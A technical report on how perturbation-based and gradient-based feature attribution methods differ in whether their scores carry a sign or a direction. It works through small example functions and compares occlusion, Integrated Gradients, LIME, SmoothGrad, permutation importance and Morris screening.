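# Signed and unsigned effects in perturbation-based feature attribution

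## Feature attribution and the three meanings of a sign

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called an attribution score, for how much it mattered. The model is a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns an output f(x). A feature can be an applicant's income, the brightness of one pixel or the presence of a word, and the output can be a predicted price or the score a classifier gives to the label "cat".

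These attribution scores describe the model, not the world. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) separates attribution, which splits one prediction into per-feature contributions, from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. A lender's model may well give higher scores to people with higher incomes, but without assumptions about how the data were generated, we can't tell from an attribution score whether a raise would make a particular borrower more likely to repay.

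Most attribution scores have a sign. In some widely used methods, a positive score means that increasing the feature would increase the output, but in others it doesn't, even when the method has worked as intended.

### How the methods compute a score

Perturbation-based methods deliberately alter the input and run the model again. The output change is the output after the perturbation minus the output before it.

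Occlusion perturbs an input by covering part of it. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball" instead. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), occluded one feature at a time by setting xᵢ to zero and computing f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0). This is the output change with its sign flipped, so a feature gets a positive score if removing it lowers the output. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016) interprets occlusion maps the same way. A region whose removal lowers the "tiger cat" score is evidence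 for a tiger cat, and a region whose removal raises it may belong to another class in the image.

Feature permutation shuffles one feature's values across a set of inputs and measures how much worse the model then predicts. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici defined a version for any prediction model in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). Their version gives each feature one score for the whole dataset. Busch, Zečević and colleagues adapted the method to score features for a single input in *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* (2022). Their variant, local feature permutation, replaces the dataset with random perturbations around that input and averages the results.

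Other methods use the gradient, the list of slopes of f at the input, one for each feature with the others held fixed. If the slope for a feature is +2, raising that feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. Using gradients to explain image classifiers goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which approximated the class score near an image by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient, and ranked pixels by the size of those weights. Its published saliency maps take the absolute value of each weight and so discard the sign. Busch and colleagues use "Saliency" for the gradient with its sign kept, and this report does the same from here on.

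LIME measures something similar without access to the model's derivatives. It fits a local linear model, a weighted sum of features that approximates f only near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran f on perturbed copies of the input and fitted the linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

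Integrated Gradients needs one more ingredient, a baseline. This is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justified it by the way people assign blame: to hold a cause responsible, one compares what happened with what would have happened without it. Their method averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by how far the feature moved:

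IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores of all features then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

### One function, three answers

The simplest model that shows the problem is f(x) = 2x, with input x = −1 and baseline 0. Its output is −2.

| Method | Calculation | Score | What a positive score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME on continuous features | slope of 2x | +2 | The output rises when the feature increases |
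| Occlusion | f(−1) − f(0) | −2 | The feature's present value raises the output relative to the reference value |
| Integrated Gradients | (−1 − 0) × 2 | −2 | The same as for occlusion |
| Local feature permutation | average over steps of equal size up and down | 0 | The output is on average higher here than at nearby points |

The zero in the last row is the average of two nonzero output changes. Moving x up by 0.5 takes the output from −2 to −1, a change of +1, and moving it down by 0.5 takes the output to −3, a change of −1. This cancellation happens for any step size as long as the steps up and down balance.

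All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Increasing x raises the output by 2 per unit. Having x at −1 instead of 0 lowers the output by 2. The output at −1 is the average of the outputs on either side of it. Only the gradient shows which way the output goes when x increases.

The disagreement is easy to miss because it often vanishes. At x = +1 the gradient is still +2, but occlusion and Integrated Gradients now give +2 as well, so anyone who tried only positive inputs would conclude that the methods agree. The baseline matters just as much. If x stays at −1 and the baseline moves from 0 to −3, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give f(−1) − f(−3) = +4. The model and the input are unchanged, but the score switches sign because −1 is below the old baseline and above the new one.

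Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that for a linear model f(x) = w·x, the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and a version of LIME with continuous perturbations all return the weights w, while occlusion, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LIME with on/off perturbations return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They confirmed this on a linear regression trained on World Health Organization life-expectancy data, explaining 100 randomly chosen test points. This is awkward for tabular data, because practitioners commonly standardise features to a mean of zero, which makes every below-average value negative. Occlusion with a zero baseline then gives each of those values a score of the opposite sign to its weight.

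### Local methods and baseline methods

A local method describes how the output responds to small changes around the input, while a baseline method divides up the output difference between the input and a chosen reference input. Ancona and colleagues illustrated this distinction with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a further dollar belongs in the second investment, regardless of how much is already in either. If the person holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, then against a baseline of nothing invested, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper gives the second contribution as $1,000, which is an error, since its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) The local method therefore ranks the second investment higher, which is useful for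 deciding where to put the next dollar, while the baseline method ranks the first higher, which is useful for explaining where the total came from.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the gradient fails as an attribution, using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1. The gradient therefore fails to account for the difference from the baseline, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change at x = 2.

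Researchers still disagree about which aim counts as explanation. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects the gradient and SmoothGrad as measures of individual effects because, in its regression example, both methods gave three linear features a score of about one whatever their values. Han and colleagues recommend the same two methods for continuous data because of the same behaviour, which recovers a linear model's weights. A constant score of one correctly describes a slope, but it does not measure how much a particular applicant's income added to a prediction. The approach in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) seems sensible. It multiplies a local score by the input before using it to estimate a change in output, and otherwise compares local methods only with other local methods.

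Ancona and colleagues called baseline methods "global". In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) switched to "baseline-oriented", because elsewhere a global explanation means an explanation of the whole model. This report's term "baseline method" follows their usage. They explain that a positive score from a local method means that increasing the feature slightly should raise the output, while a positive score from a baseline method means that the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value raises the output.

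### Why "signed" and "directed" are not synonyms

Occlusion's score of −2 has a sign but not a direction, because the score alone does not show whether the feature is above or below its baseline. A reader who knows the feature's value (−1) and its baseline (0) can recover the direction by dividing −2 by the displacement, −1 − 0 = −1. The result, +2, is the average slope between the two points. This equals the slope at the input if the function is a straight line, but may not if it is curved.

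So two properties need separate words, and three terms cover the cases:

- A directed score has a sign that shows whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases. Busch and colleagues call the property Directedness. The gradient has it, and so does LIME on continuous features.
- An undirected score ignores which way the feature moved. It may still be negative, as occlusion and Integrated Gradients were at x = −1.
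- An unsigned score is never negative. The absolute gradients in the maps of Simonyan and colleagues are unsigned, and so is a mean absolute or squared output change.

The mean output change is the new output minus the original output, averaged over random perturbations of a feature with signs kept. It is undirected, and it is negative when the input is at a peak of the output. Busch and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their local feature permutation scores are positive at the same point.

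LIME belongs among the directed methods only with the qualification "on continuous features". In the original paper, the linear model's inputs are zeros and ones that record whether a word or an image patch is present, so a coefficient compares presence with absence. Garreau and von Luxburg explain in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that the standard implementation for tabular data cuts each continuous feature into bins, by default at the quartiles, and replaces the feature with a 1 if a perturbed copy falls in the same bin as the input and a 0 otherwise. They point out that this loses the obvious link with the gradient. A positive coefficient here means that being in the input's bin raises the prediction.

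*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) includes an example from a model of Boston house prices. LIME gave a positive score to a low value of LSTAT, the dataset's measure of the "lower status" share of the local population. The score means that the low value pushed the predicted price up. A reader who thought it meant that prices rise with LSTAT would have the relationship backwards. Some other implementations skip the binning, so the signs of two sets of LIME scores may have different meanings.

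### What a user loses without direction

Suppose a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that income mattered to the decision, but not whether it counted for or against them. The applicant can probably guess. Guessing is much harder if the feature is the number of open credit accounts, and an unsigned score can make the guess worse.

Suppose the bank's model scores an applicant with x accounts as f(x) = 4x − x², which rises up to two accounts and then falls, and the applicant has three. Against a baseline of no accounts, occlusion and Integrated Gradides both give f(3) − f(0) = +3, meaning that the accounts raise the score compared with having none. An applicant who takes the +3 as advice and opens a fourth account sees the score fall from 3 to 0. The gradient at three accounts is −2, which correctly indicates that adding an account would lower the score. The mean output change over one account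 more and one fewer is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, meaning that three accounts score better than the average of two and four, but this doesn't show that closing one account would raise the score to 4.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure extends beyond odd-looking curves. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular baseline method that averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only such scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The result is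 worst-case over all models in the class, so it doesn't by itself show that a positive SHAP value usually misleads. But the paper also reports failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets.

Researchers still draw conclusions about direction from these scores. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that used SHAP or LIME and identified claims about direction as one of the two main kinds of conclusion. One study they cite suggested that customers with high values of the features with large SHAP values were more likely to leave. About 42.5% of the papers went further and treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data. This adds a second source of error, because the model may not match the world even when a score's sign matches the direction of the feature's effect in the model.

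The gradient holds only for small changes. For an applicant with one account, the gradient is +2, and a second account raises the score from 3 to 4, but having four accounts lowers it to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly at the values the user cares about, which for this applicant are two and four accounts.

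## How perturbation methods summarise output changes

A perturbation method usually runs the model many times for each feature and then reports a single score. How the method combines the output changes determines whether the score has a direction, or even a sign.

### From many changes to one number

A perturbation method gives a feature, or a group of features, a new value and records the change in the output. It repeats this with other new values and summarises the results. Occlusion substitutes a fixed reference value, permutation substitutes a value from another input, and other methods add a random displacement.

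The meaning of a perturbation score depends mostly on how the output changes are summarised. Four common summaries are the mean with signs kept, the mean absolute value, the mean square and the standard deviation. The order of subtraction determines the sign of each change. Busch and colleagues describe the choice of perturbation size as a trade-off between precise scores for the immediate neighbourhood and more robust scores for a wider one.

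A bank's model, f(x) = 4x − x², scores an applicant with x credit accounts and illustrates the difference between signed and unsigned effects. For an applicant with three accounts, removing one changes the score by +1, and adding one changes it by −3. For an applicant with two accounts, which gives the highest score, adding or removing one changes the score by −1.

| Summary of the output changes | Three accounts (+1, −3) | Two accounts (−1, −1) |
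|---|---|---|
| Mean, signs kept | −1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 1 |
| Mean square | 5 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0 |

The mean output change is the same for both applicants, although one could gain by closing an account and the other can only lose. The mean absolute value gives the typical size of a change but not its direction. The mean square also ignores direction, but gives large changes more weight. At three accounts, the change of −3 makes up three quarters of the total absolute change and nine tenths of the total squared change. The mean square is in squared units, so people often take its square root before comparing it with other quantities.

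The standard deviation measures how much the changes differ from one another, not how large they are. It is zero at two accounts because both changes are −1. A feature can therefore matter a good deal even when the standard deviation of its changes is zero.

The mean square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. At three accounts, this gives 5 = 1 + 4. When positive and negative changes cancel and the mean is zero, the mean square equals the square of the standard deviation.

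### One neighbour, one swap, ten repeats

To permute a feature when there is only one input, Busch and colleagues generated a second input to swap values with. For an input x and a feature i, their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Perturb x at random, up to a chosen maximum, to make one neighbour x̃.
2. Put x and x̃ in a batch of two and record the model's output for each.
3. Swap the two values of feature i. The input x now has the neighbour's value for that feature and its own values for all the others.
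4. Run the model again and subtract each new output from the corresponding original output.
5. Keep the result for x and discard the result for x̃.
6. Do all of this ten times and average the ten results.

Written out, the score is

FPᵢ(x) = (1/10) × Σⱼ [ f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by the value in neighbour j) ]

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, the input is (3, 2) and the first neighbour is (4, 1). The original output is 6. Replacing the first feature with the neighbour's value gives (4, 2), whose output is 8, so the result is 6 − 8 = −2. Replacing only the second feature gives (3, 1), whose output is 3, so the result is 6 − 3 = +3. The output rises with both features here, but the results have opposite signs because the neighbour's value is higher for the first feature and lower for the second. The score is undirected because its sign depends on the neighbour in this way.

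The neighbour differs from x in both features, but each swap moves only one value across, so each result measures the effect of one feature. In the same experiments, LIME varied several features at once and used the linear fit to separate their effects. The discarded result would have measured the effect at a different point from x. Swapping the first feature turns the neighbour from (4, 1) into (3, 1), which gives the effect of x₁ when x₂ is 1, but x has x₂ = 2.

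On a constant slope, upward and downward changes cancel on average, but they seldom cancel exactly in only ten random draws. For f(x) = 2x with displacements drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, a single output change has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the average of ten has one of about 0.18. Scores of 0.2 in either direction will therefore be common, although the expected score is zero.

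Busch and colleagues saw this in their plots, where areas that should have been blank were speckled with positive and negative scores. The speckle was stronger where a feature had a larger effect, and its strength was comparable to the Saliency scores. This is because the noise in an average is proportional to the spread of the numbers being averaged, so the speckle reflected the size of the effects that had cancelled out in the mean. Reporting the standard deviation of the ten results would have shown this directly.

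### The sign convention in Captum

Busch and colleagues used Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, for the shuffling and the subtraction. Captum's overview page, *Algorithm Descriptions*, describes feature permutation as computing the change in output or loss, without specifying the order of subtraction. The pseudocode in Captum's *Feature Permutation* defines a feature's importance as the error before shuffling minus the error after. The source code uses the same order for any quantity the user supplies, subtracting the value for the altered input from the value for the original.

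So the applicant with three accounts, whose mean output change is −1, would have an expected score of +1 with these two steps.

Under this convention, following the pseudocode exactly and supplying an error gives the most important features the most negative scores. If shuffling a feature raises the error from 10% to 30%, for example, its importance is 10 − 30 = −20 percentage points. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, instead defines importance as the drop in the model's performance score, so an important feature gets a positive score. Sorting both sets of scores from high to low therefore puts the most important features at the bottom of the first list and the top of the second.

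Captum also lets the user supply the model's raw output instead of an error, as Busch and colleagues did, with the warning that this "may or may not provide a meaningful attribution". The warning is fair, because the result then measures how the output at this input compares with the output at its neighbours, which is not what most people understand by permutation importance.

The single-input version needs a second input in the batch because Captum can't shuffle a batch of one. Captum also redraws any shuffle that leaves every value in place, so with two inputs every repeat swaps their values. Without the redraw, about half the repeats would return zero, halving the average score. The library now has an option to average several shuffles of the same batch, but this can't replace the ten repeats, because a batch of two has only one possible swap and the variation has to come from new neighbours.

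### Breiman's permutation importance has no direction to lose

The original permutation importance uses a similar shuffle but measures the increase in classification error. In *Random Forests*, Breiman used a classifier made of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. For each tree, he took the examples outside that tree's sample, shuffled one variable's values among them and ran them down the tree. He then compared the trees' majority vote for each example with its true class. The variable's importance was the percentage increase in the misclassification rate over the rate with all variables intact.

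An error rate measures how often predictions are wrong, not which way they moved. Breiman, for example, predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest that used all 16. The vote evidently separated the parties, but its importance score doesn't show whether a yes made a member more likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. The score would be the same if every yes and no on that issue were swapped.

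In Breiman's version of permutation importance, a negative value means that shuffling a variable happened to improve the predictions, which can occur by chance when the variable is useless. A negative permutation importance therefore does not indicate a negative effect on the output. Breiman's score also requires the true labels, unlike the score of Busch and colleagues.

Breiman pointed out a further limit, which comes from shuffling one variable at a time. In a diabetes dataset, variable 8 had the second-largest importance after variable 2. Yet adding variable 8 to a model that used only variable 2 reduced the error from 29.7% to just 29.4%, because the two carry some of the same information. A forest relies on both, so shuffling either one increases its error.

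### Elementary effects

Researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output, encountered cancellation well before this work on single-input scores. Their models, mostly simulations of physical or biological systems, can have dozens of inputs and take a long time to run, so a quick first pass to find the inputs that matter is useful. Max Morris proposed one in 1991, in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*.

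The Morris method first puts all inputs on the same scale, usually from 0 to 1, and divides each range into a few levels. It then picks a random starting point and changes the inputs one at a time, in random order, until each has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect for the input that moved:

EEᵢ = [ f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₖ) ] / Δ

where Δ is the step. A sequence of this kind, called a trajectory, costs k + 1 runs for k inputs and yields one elementary effect for each. The method repeats it from r starting points, so a model with 20 inputs and ten trajectories needs 210 runs.

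An elementary effect is an output change divided by the step that produced it, so it approximates the slope and is a directed score.

For each input, Morris summarised the r elementary effects by their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. *Designs for Estimating Elementary Effects of Simulator Experiments* (2013) explains how he interpreted them together. If both are small, the input has little influence. A large mean with a small standard deviation indicates a strong linear effect. A large standard deviation, whatever the mean, indicates a non-linear effect or an interaction with other inputs.

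The mean can hide an input's influence when positive and negative effects cancel. The bank's model, f(x) = x(4 − x), gives outputs of 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for zero to four accounts. Starting from x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with a step of 1, the elementary effects are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so their mean is 0. Ranking inputs by the mean alone would put the number of accounts at the bottom, together with inputs that the model ignores.

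Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe this as a risk of missing an influential input. The opposite mistake, flagging an input that does nothing, is less of a risk with this mean. Morris's method also reports the standard deviation, which can reveal the problem. Here the standard deviation of the four effects is about 2.6, and a low mean with a high standard deviation suggests that the effects change sign. But this requires checking both numbers for every pair of input and output, which is slow for a model as large as the one Campolongo and colleagues used, which simulates the atmospheric chemistry of a gas involved in climate change.

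### What the absolute value repairs and what it discards

They solved this by averaging the absolute values of the elementary effects, so that effects of opposite sign no longer cancel. This average, written μ*, is enough on its own to rank the inputs. For the bank's model, it is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.

The table compares the bank's model with three other functions at the same four starting points.

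| Function | Elementary effects | Mean, μ | Mean absolute value, μ* | Mean square | Sample standard deviation, σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x²/2 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 5.25 | 1.3 |
| x(4 − x) | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
| x(x − 4) | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 |

All four have a mean absolute value of 2. This is a reasonable measure of how much the input matters, but it doesn't show that two of the functions only rise, one rises and then falls, and one falls and then rises.

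Campolongo and colleagues acknowledged the loss and noted that the ordinary mean, μ, recovers some of it and requires no extra runs. They wrote that if μ and the mean absolute value, μ*, are both high, the effects all have the same sign. This is slightly too strong, because effects of 5, 5, 5 and −1 give a high μ (3.5) and a high μ* (4) even though one effect is negative. The effects all have the same sign only if μ and μ* are equal in size. If they aren't, half their sum is the average upward contribution and half of μ* − μ is the average downward one, which here are 3.75 and 0.25.

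The pair can't show where the output rises and where it falls. The hill x(4 − x) and the valley x(x − 4) have identical values in every summary column of the table. A bank that saw only these summaries would know that the number of accounts matters and that its effect changes sign, but not whether a moderate number is best or worst.

The absolute value is also useful for groups of inputs. If the method moves one input in a group up and another down at the same time, the group as a whole has not increased, so a signed effect has no clear direction, but the size of the output change is still meaningful. Campolongo and colleagues tested this on a standard function with nine inputs in three groups, for which they could calculate exactly how much of the output's variance involved each group. With ten trajectories, μ* ranked the groups correctly in two of three cases. In the third, where every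 group mixed important and unimportant inputs and the groups' exact shares were close (0.44, 0.39 and 0.43), it put the last two in the wrong order.

Squaring the effects also prevents cancellation. Campolongo and colleagues considered it but kept the absolute value, because a few extreme effects distort a mean of absolute values less. The squared version has a theoretical advantage, however. Qian and Mahdi (2020) explain in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* that, if the inputs are evenly distributed, the mean squared slope divided by π² times the output's variance is an upper limit on the share of that variance that involves the input. They give no such limit for the mean absolute value.

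The choice between mean absolute effects and mean squared slopes can change how far apart two inputs appear. Qian and Mahdi applied both measures to Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with every input between 0 and 1. The mean absolute effects of X₁ and X₄ were almost equal, at 1.04 and 1.00, but their mean squared slopes were 1.33 and 1.00. The slope of X₁² runs from 0 to 2, and squaring gives extra weight to the larger slopes.

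### Why the spread stays in the report

Practitioners who use μ* generally also report the standard deviation, σ. The implementation for the statistics language R, documented in Pujol and Weber's *morris {sensitivity}*, computes μ, μ* and σ. *Procedure*, a guide to the method from mogp-emulator, a software package for approximating slow simulations, recommends plotting μ or μ* against σ to separate inputs with steady effects from those with variable effects.

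In Qian and Mahdi's example, the standard deviation distinguishes two inputs that are nearly tied on μ*. It is 0.58 for X₁, whose effect depends on where it starts, and 0.00 for X₄. Raising X₄ by a given amount always has the same effect, so the mean describes that effect completely.

A large spread can come from either an interaction or a curve, though, and the method cannot distinguish between them. The output is a straight line in X₂, but the effects of X₂ have a standard deviation of 0.28 because the line's slope equals X₃, which differs from one starting point to the next. Qian and Mahdi use variance-based methods to separate the two causes, but these need more computation. A large spread also does not prove that any effects changed sign. In the table above, x²/2 has a spread of 1.3 and never falls, so the ordinary mean is still worth reporting with the other two measures.

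The standard deviation must use the signed effects, because the absolute values 3, 1, 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of only about 1.2, which would make the hill look steadier than the curve that only rises. Qian and Mahdi divide the sum of squared deviations by r − 1, which gives 2.6 for the hill, while mogp-emulator divides it by r, which gives 2.2. With the usual ten or more trajectories, the two results differ by about 5% at most.

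Attribution software offers similar choices. Captum's Noise Tunnel tool adds random noise to the input several times, applies any attribution method to each noisy copy and returns the mean, mean square or variance of the scores, whichever the user picks. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so any two of these determine the third, except for the sign of the mean. A user who wants to detect cancellation needs two of them.

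Some evidence suggests that the Morris summaries work on image classifiers. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ranked the images' 784 pixels by several sensitivity measures. They tested how well the digits could be classified from only the highest-ranked pixels. With the top 84, the Morris rankings gave the best accuracy, and both μ* and σ did well, while the mean squared slope gave inconsistent results. The two methods also sampled the images differently, so this doesn't show that absolute values work better than squares in general. The test also measures only whether a ranking finds the pixels that matter, so a ranking can do well without containing any information about the direction of their effects.

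### Cancellation across inputs and around one input

The zero in the Morris example and the zero that local feature permutation gives on a straight line both come from positive and negative numbers cancelling, but they occur under nearly opposite conditions.

| Function | Mean elementary effect from x = 0, 1, 2, 3 | Mean output change around x = 2, one step up and one down |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 0 |
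| x(4 − x) | 0 | −1 |
| x(x − 4) | 0 | +1 |

The Morris mean averages slopes measured at different input values. Because the method divides each change in output by the step, a step up that raises the output and a step down that lowers it both give positive slopes. Slopes can cancel only if the function rises in some places and falls in others. Campolongo and colleagues attribute such changes of sign to the values of the other inputs. The bank's model has only one input, but its slopes can still change sign if the curve changes direction.

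The mean output change is taken at one input and does not divide by the step, so the changes on either side cancel where the function keeps rising or keeps falling, as on the line 2x. At the top of the hill and the bottom of the valley, both changes have the same sign, so they don't cancel. It can therefore distinguish the hill from the valley, which none of the Morris summaries could do, but it can't distinguish a rising line from a falling one.

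Sampling more trajectories or neighbours does not prevent the cancellation in either case, because it only brings the mean closer to its true value, which is zero. Taking absolute values does prevent it, but this removes the direction of the slope when averaging across many inputs, and the difference between a peak and a valley when averaging around one input. At x = 2, for example, the mean absolute output change is 1 for both the hill and the valley.

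## How gradients and local linear models record direction

The mean output change ignores which way the feature moved, so it is zero on a steady slope. A directed score pairs each output change with the step that produced it. For f(x) = 2x, steps of +0.5 and −0.5 change the output by +1 and −1. Gradients use division, and dividing each change by its step gives +2 both times. LIME's fitted line uses multiplication. Multiplying each change by its step gives +0.5 both times, and dividing the average product by the average squared step, 0.25, gives +2 again.

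### Dividing by the step, or multiplying by it

The gradient for feature i is the limit of a difference quotient as the step h shrinks to zero:

∂f/∂xᵢ = lim [ f(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) ] / h

Morris's elementary effects are the same quotient with a larger step.

A neural network's gradient can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to its surroundings. *SmoothGrad* (2017) smooths out these fluctuations by averaging gradients. Each gradient has a direction, so the average does too, although gradients of opposite sign can cancel.

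LIME needs only the model's outputs. With one feature and equally weighted perturbed copies, the slope of its least-squares line is

slope = cov(a, f(a)) / var(a)

where a is the perturbed value. To get the covariance, multiply each copy's distance from the average feature value by its output's distance from the average output, then average the products. Copies that are above average on both counts, or below average on both, push the slope up.

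The bank's model, f(x) = 4x − x², gives scores of 4, 3 and 0 for two, three and four accounts. The covariance of these three points is −4/3 and the variance of the feature is 2/3, so the fitted slope is −2, the same as the gradient at three accounts.

### Why SmoothGrad and LIME have the same average

SmoothGrad averages gradients, while LIME compares outputs without computing gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that the two methods nevertheless have the same expected value under certain conditions.

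They used a simplified version of LIME called C-LIME, for "continuous LIME". It keeps features as continuous numbers, gives every perturbed copy equal weight and fits an ordinary least-squares line with no penalty on large coefficients. Both methods draw their copies a from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on the input x, with covariance matrix Σ. The theorem is

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

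The matrix Σ contains the variance of the noise in each feature and the covariance of the noise between features. If the noise is independent across features and has standard deviation σ in each, the score for feature i is cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ².

The LIME half of the proof is ordinary regression:

1. Choose weights w and an intercept b to minimise the average of (w·a + b − f(a))².
2. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − w·x, where E means the average over the noise.
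3. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and substituting this b gives Σw = cov(a, f(a)).
4. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹ gives the formula.

These steps would work for noise of any shape with mean x and an invertible covariance matrix. The SmoothGrad half needs the Gaussian, because it relies on Stein's lemma:

cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)]

Here ∇f is the gradient. The lemma converts a covariance, which requires only outputs of f, into an average gradient. For one feature, this follows because the Gaussian density p satisfies p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ². The covariance, ∫(a − x)f(a)p(a)da, therefore equals −σ²∫f(a)p′(a)da. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and removes the minus sign, leaving σ² times the average slope.

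*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) derives a closely related formula from a smoothed model, whose output at any point is the average of f over Gaussian noise around that point. Differentiating the Gaussian density shows that the smoothed model's gradient at x is E[f(a)(a − x)]/σ², which is exactly the C-LIME score.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for functions with jumps, where Stein's lemma doesn't hold. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, as it can in a decision tree. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, C-LIME gives 0.80. SmoothGrad gives 0, because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump and no random copy lands exactly on it. The theorem holds for ordinary neural networks, whose outputs have no jumps, but not for tree models.

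### A cubic at its flat point

The gradient of f(x) = x³ is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0. Let the noise have standard deviation 0.5.

SmoothGrad averages the slope over the noisy copies:

E[3a²] = 3 × 0.25 = 0.75

C-LIME divides the covariance of a and a³ by the variance. Both have mean zero, so their covariance is the average of a⁴, which for a Gaussian is 3σ⁴:

E[a × a³] / σ² = 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75

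| Noise standard deviation | Gradient | SmoothGrad | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The gap between the gradient and the other two scores is 3σ², so halving σ divides it by four. Both answers are valid, since the gradient describes the cubic at exactly zero, where it is flat, and the 0.75 describes its rise on both sides of zero.

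The agreement depends on the noise distribution. If the copies come from a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation of 0.5, SmoothGrad still gives 0.75, but the fitted line has a slope of 0.45. Gaussian noise produces more extreme copies, which steepen the line fitted to a cubic.

### Does LIME turn into the gradient?

Busch and colleagues conjectured that LIME's scores approach Saliency's as the perturbation approaches zero. They based this on maps of attribution scores for linear programs, in which LIME looked increasingly like Saliency as they reduced the maximum perturbation. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, published a year earlier, provides most of a proof.

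C-LIME equals SmoothGrad at any fixed noise level, so it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks if SmoothGrad does. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, covers SmoothGrad's convergence for models whose gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. With d features and noise of standard deviation σ in each, noisy copies lie on average no further than σ√d from the input. The averaged gradient therefore differs from the gradient at the input by at most Lσ√d, which shrinks to zero as σ does.

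Busch and colleagues capped the size of their perturbations, which Gaussian noise doesn't allow, but a direct argument also covers capped perturbations. Near the input, the output is f(x) plus the slope times the step, plus a remainder of at most L/2 times the squared step. A line fit recovers the slope exactly from the first two terms. With one feature and symmetric steps no longer than h, the remainder shifts the expected slope estimate by at most Lh/2. With more features, only the constant in this bound changes.

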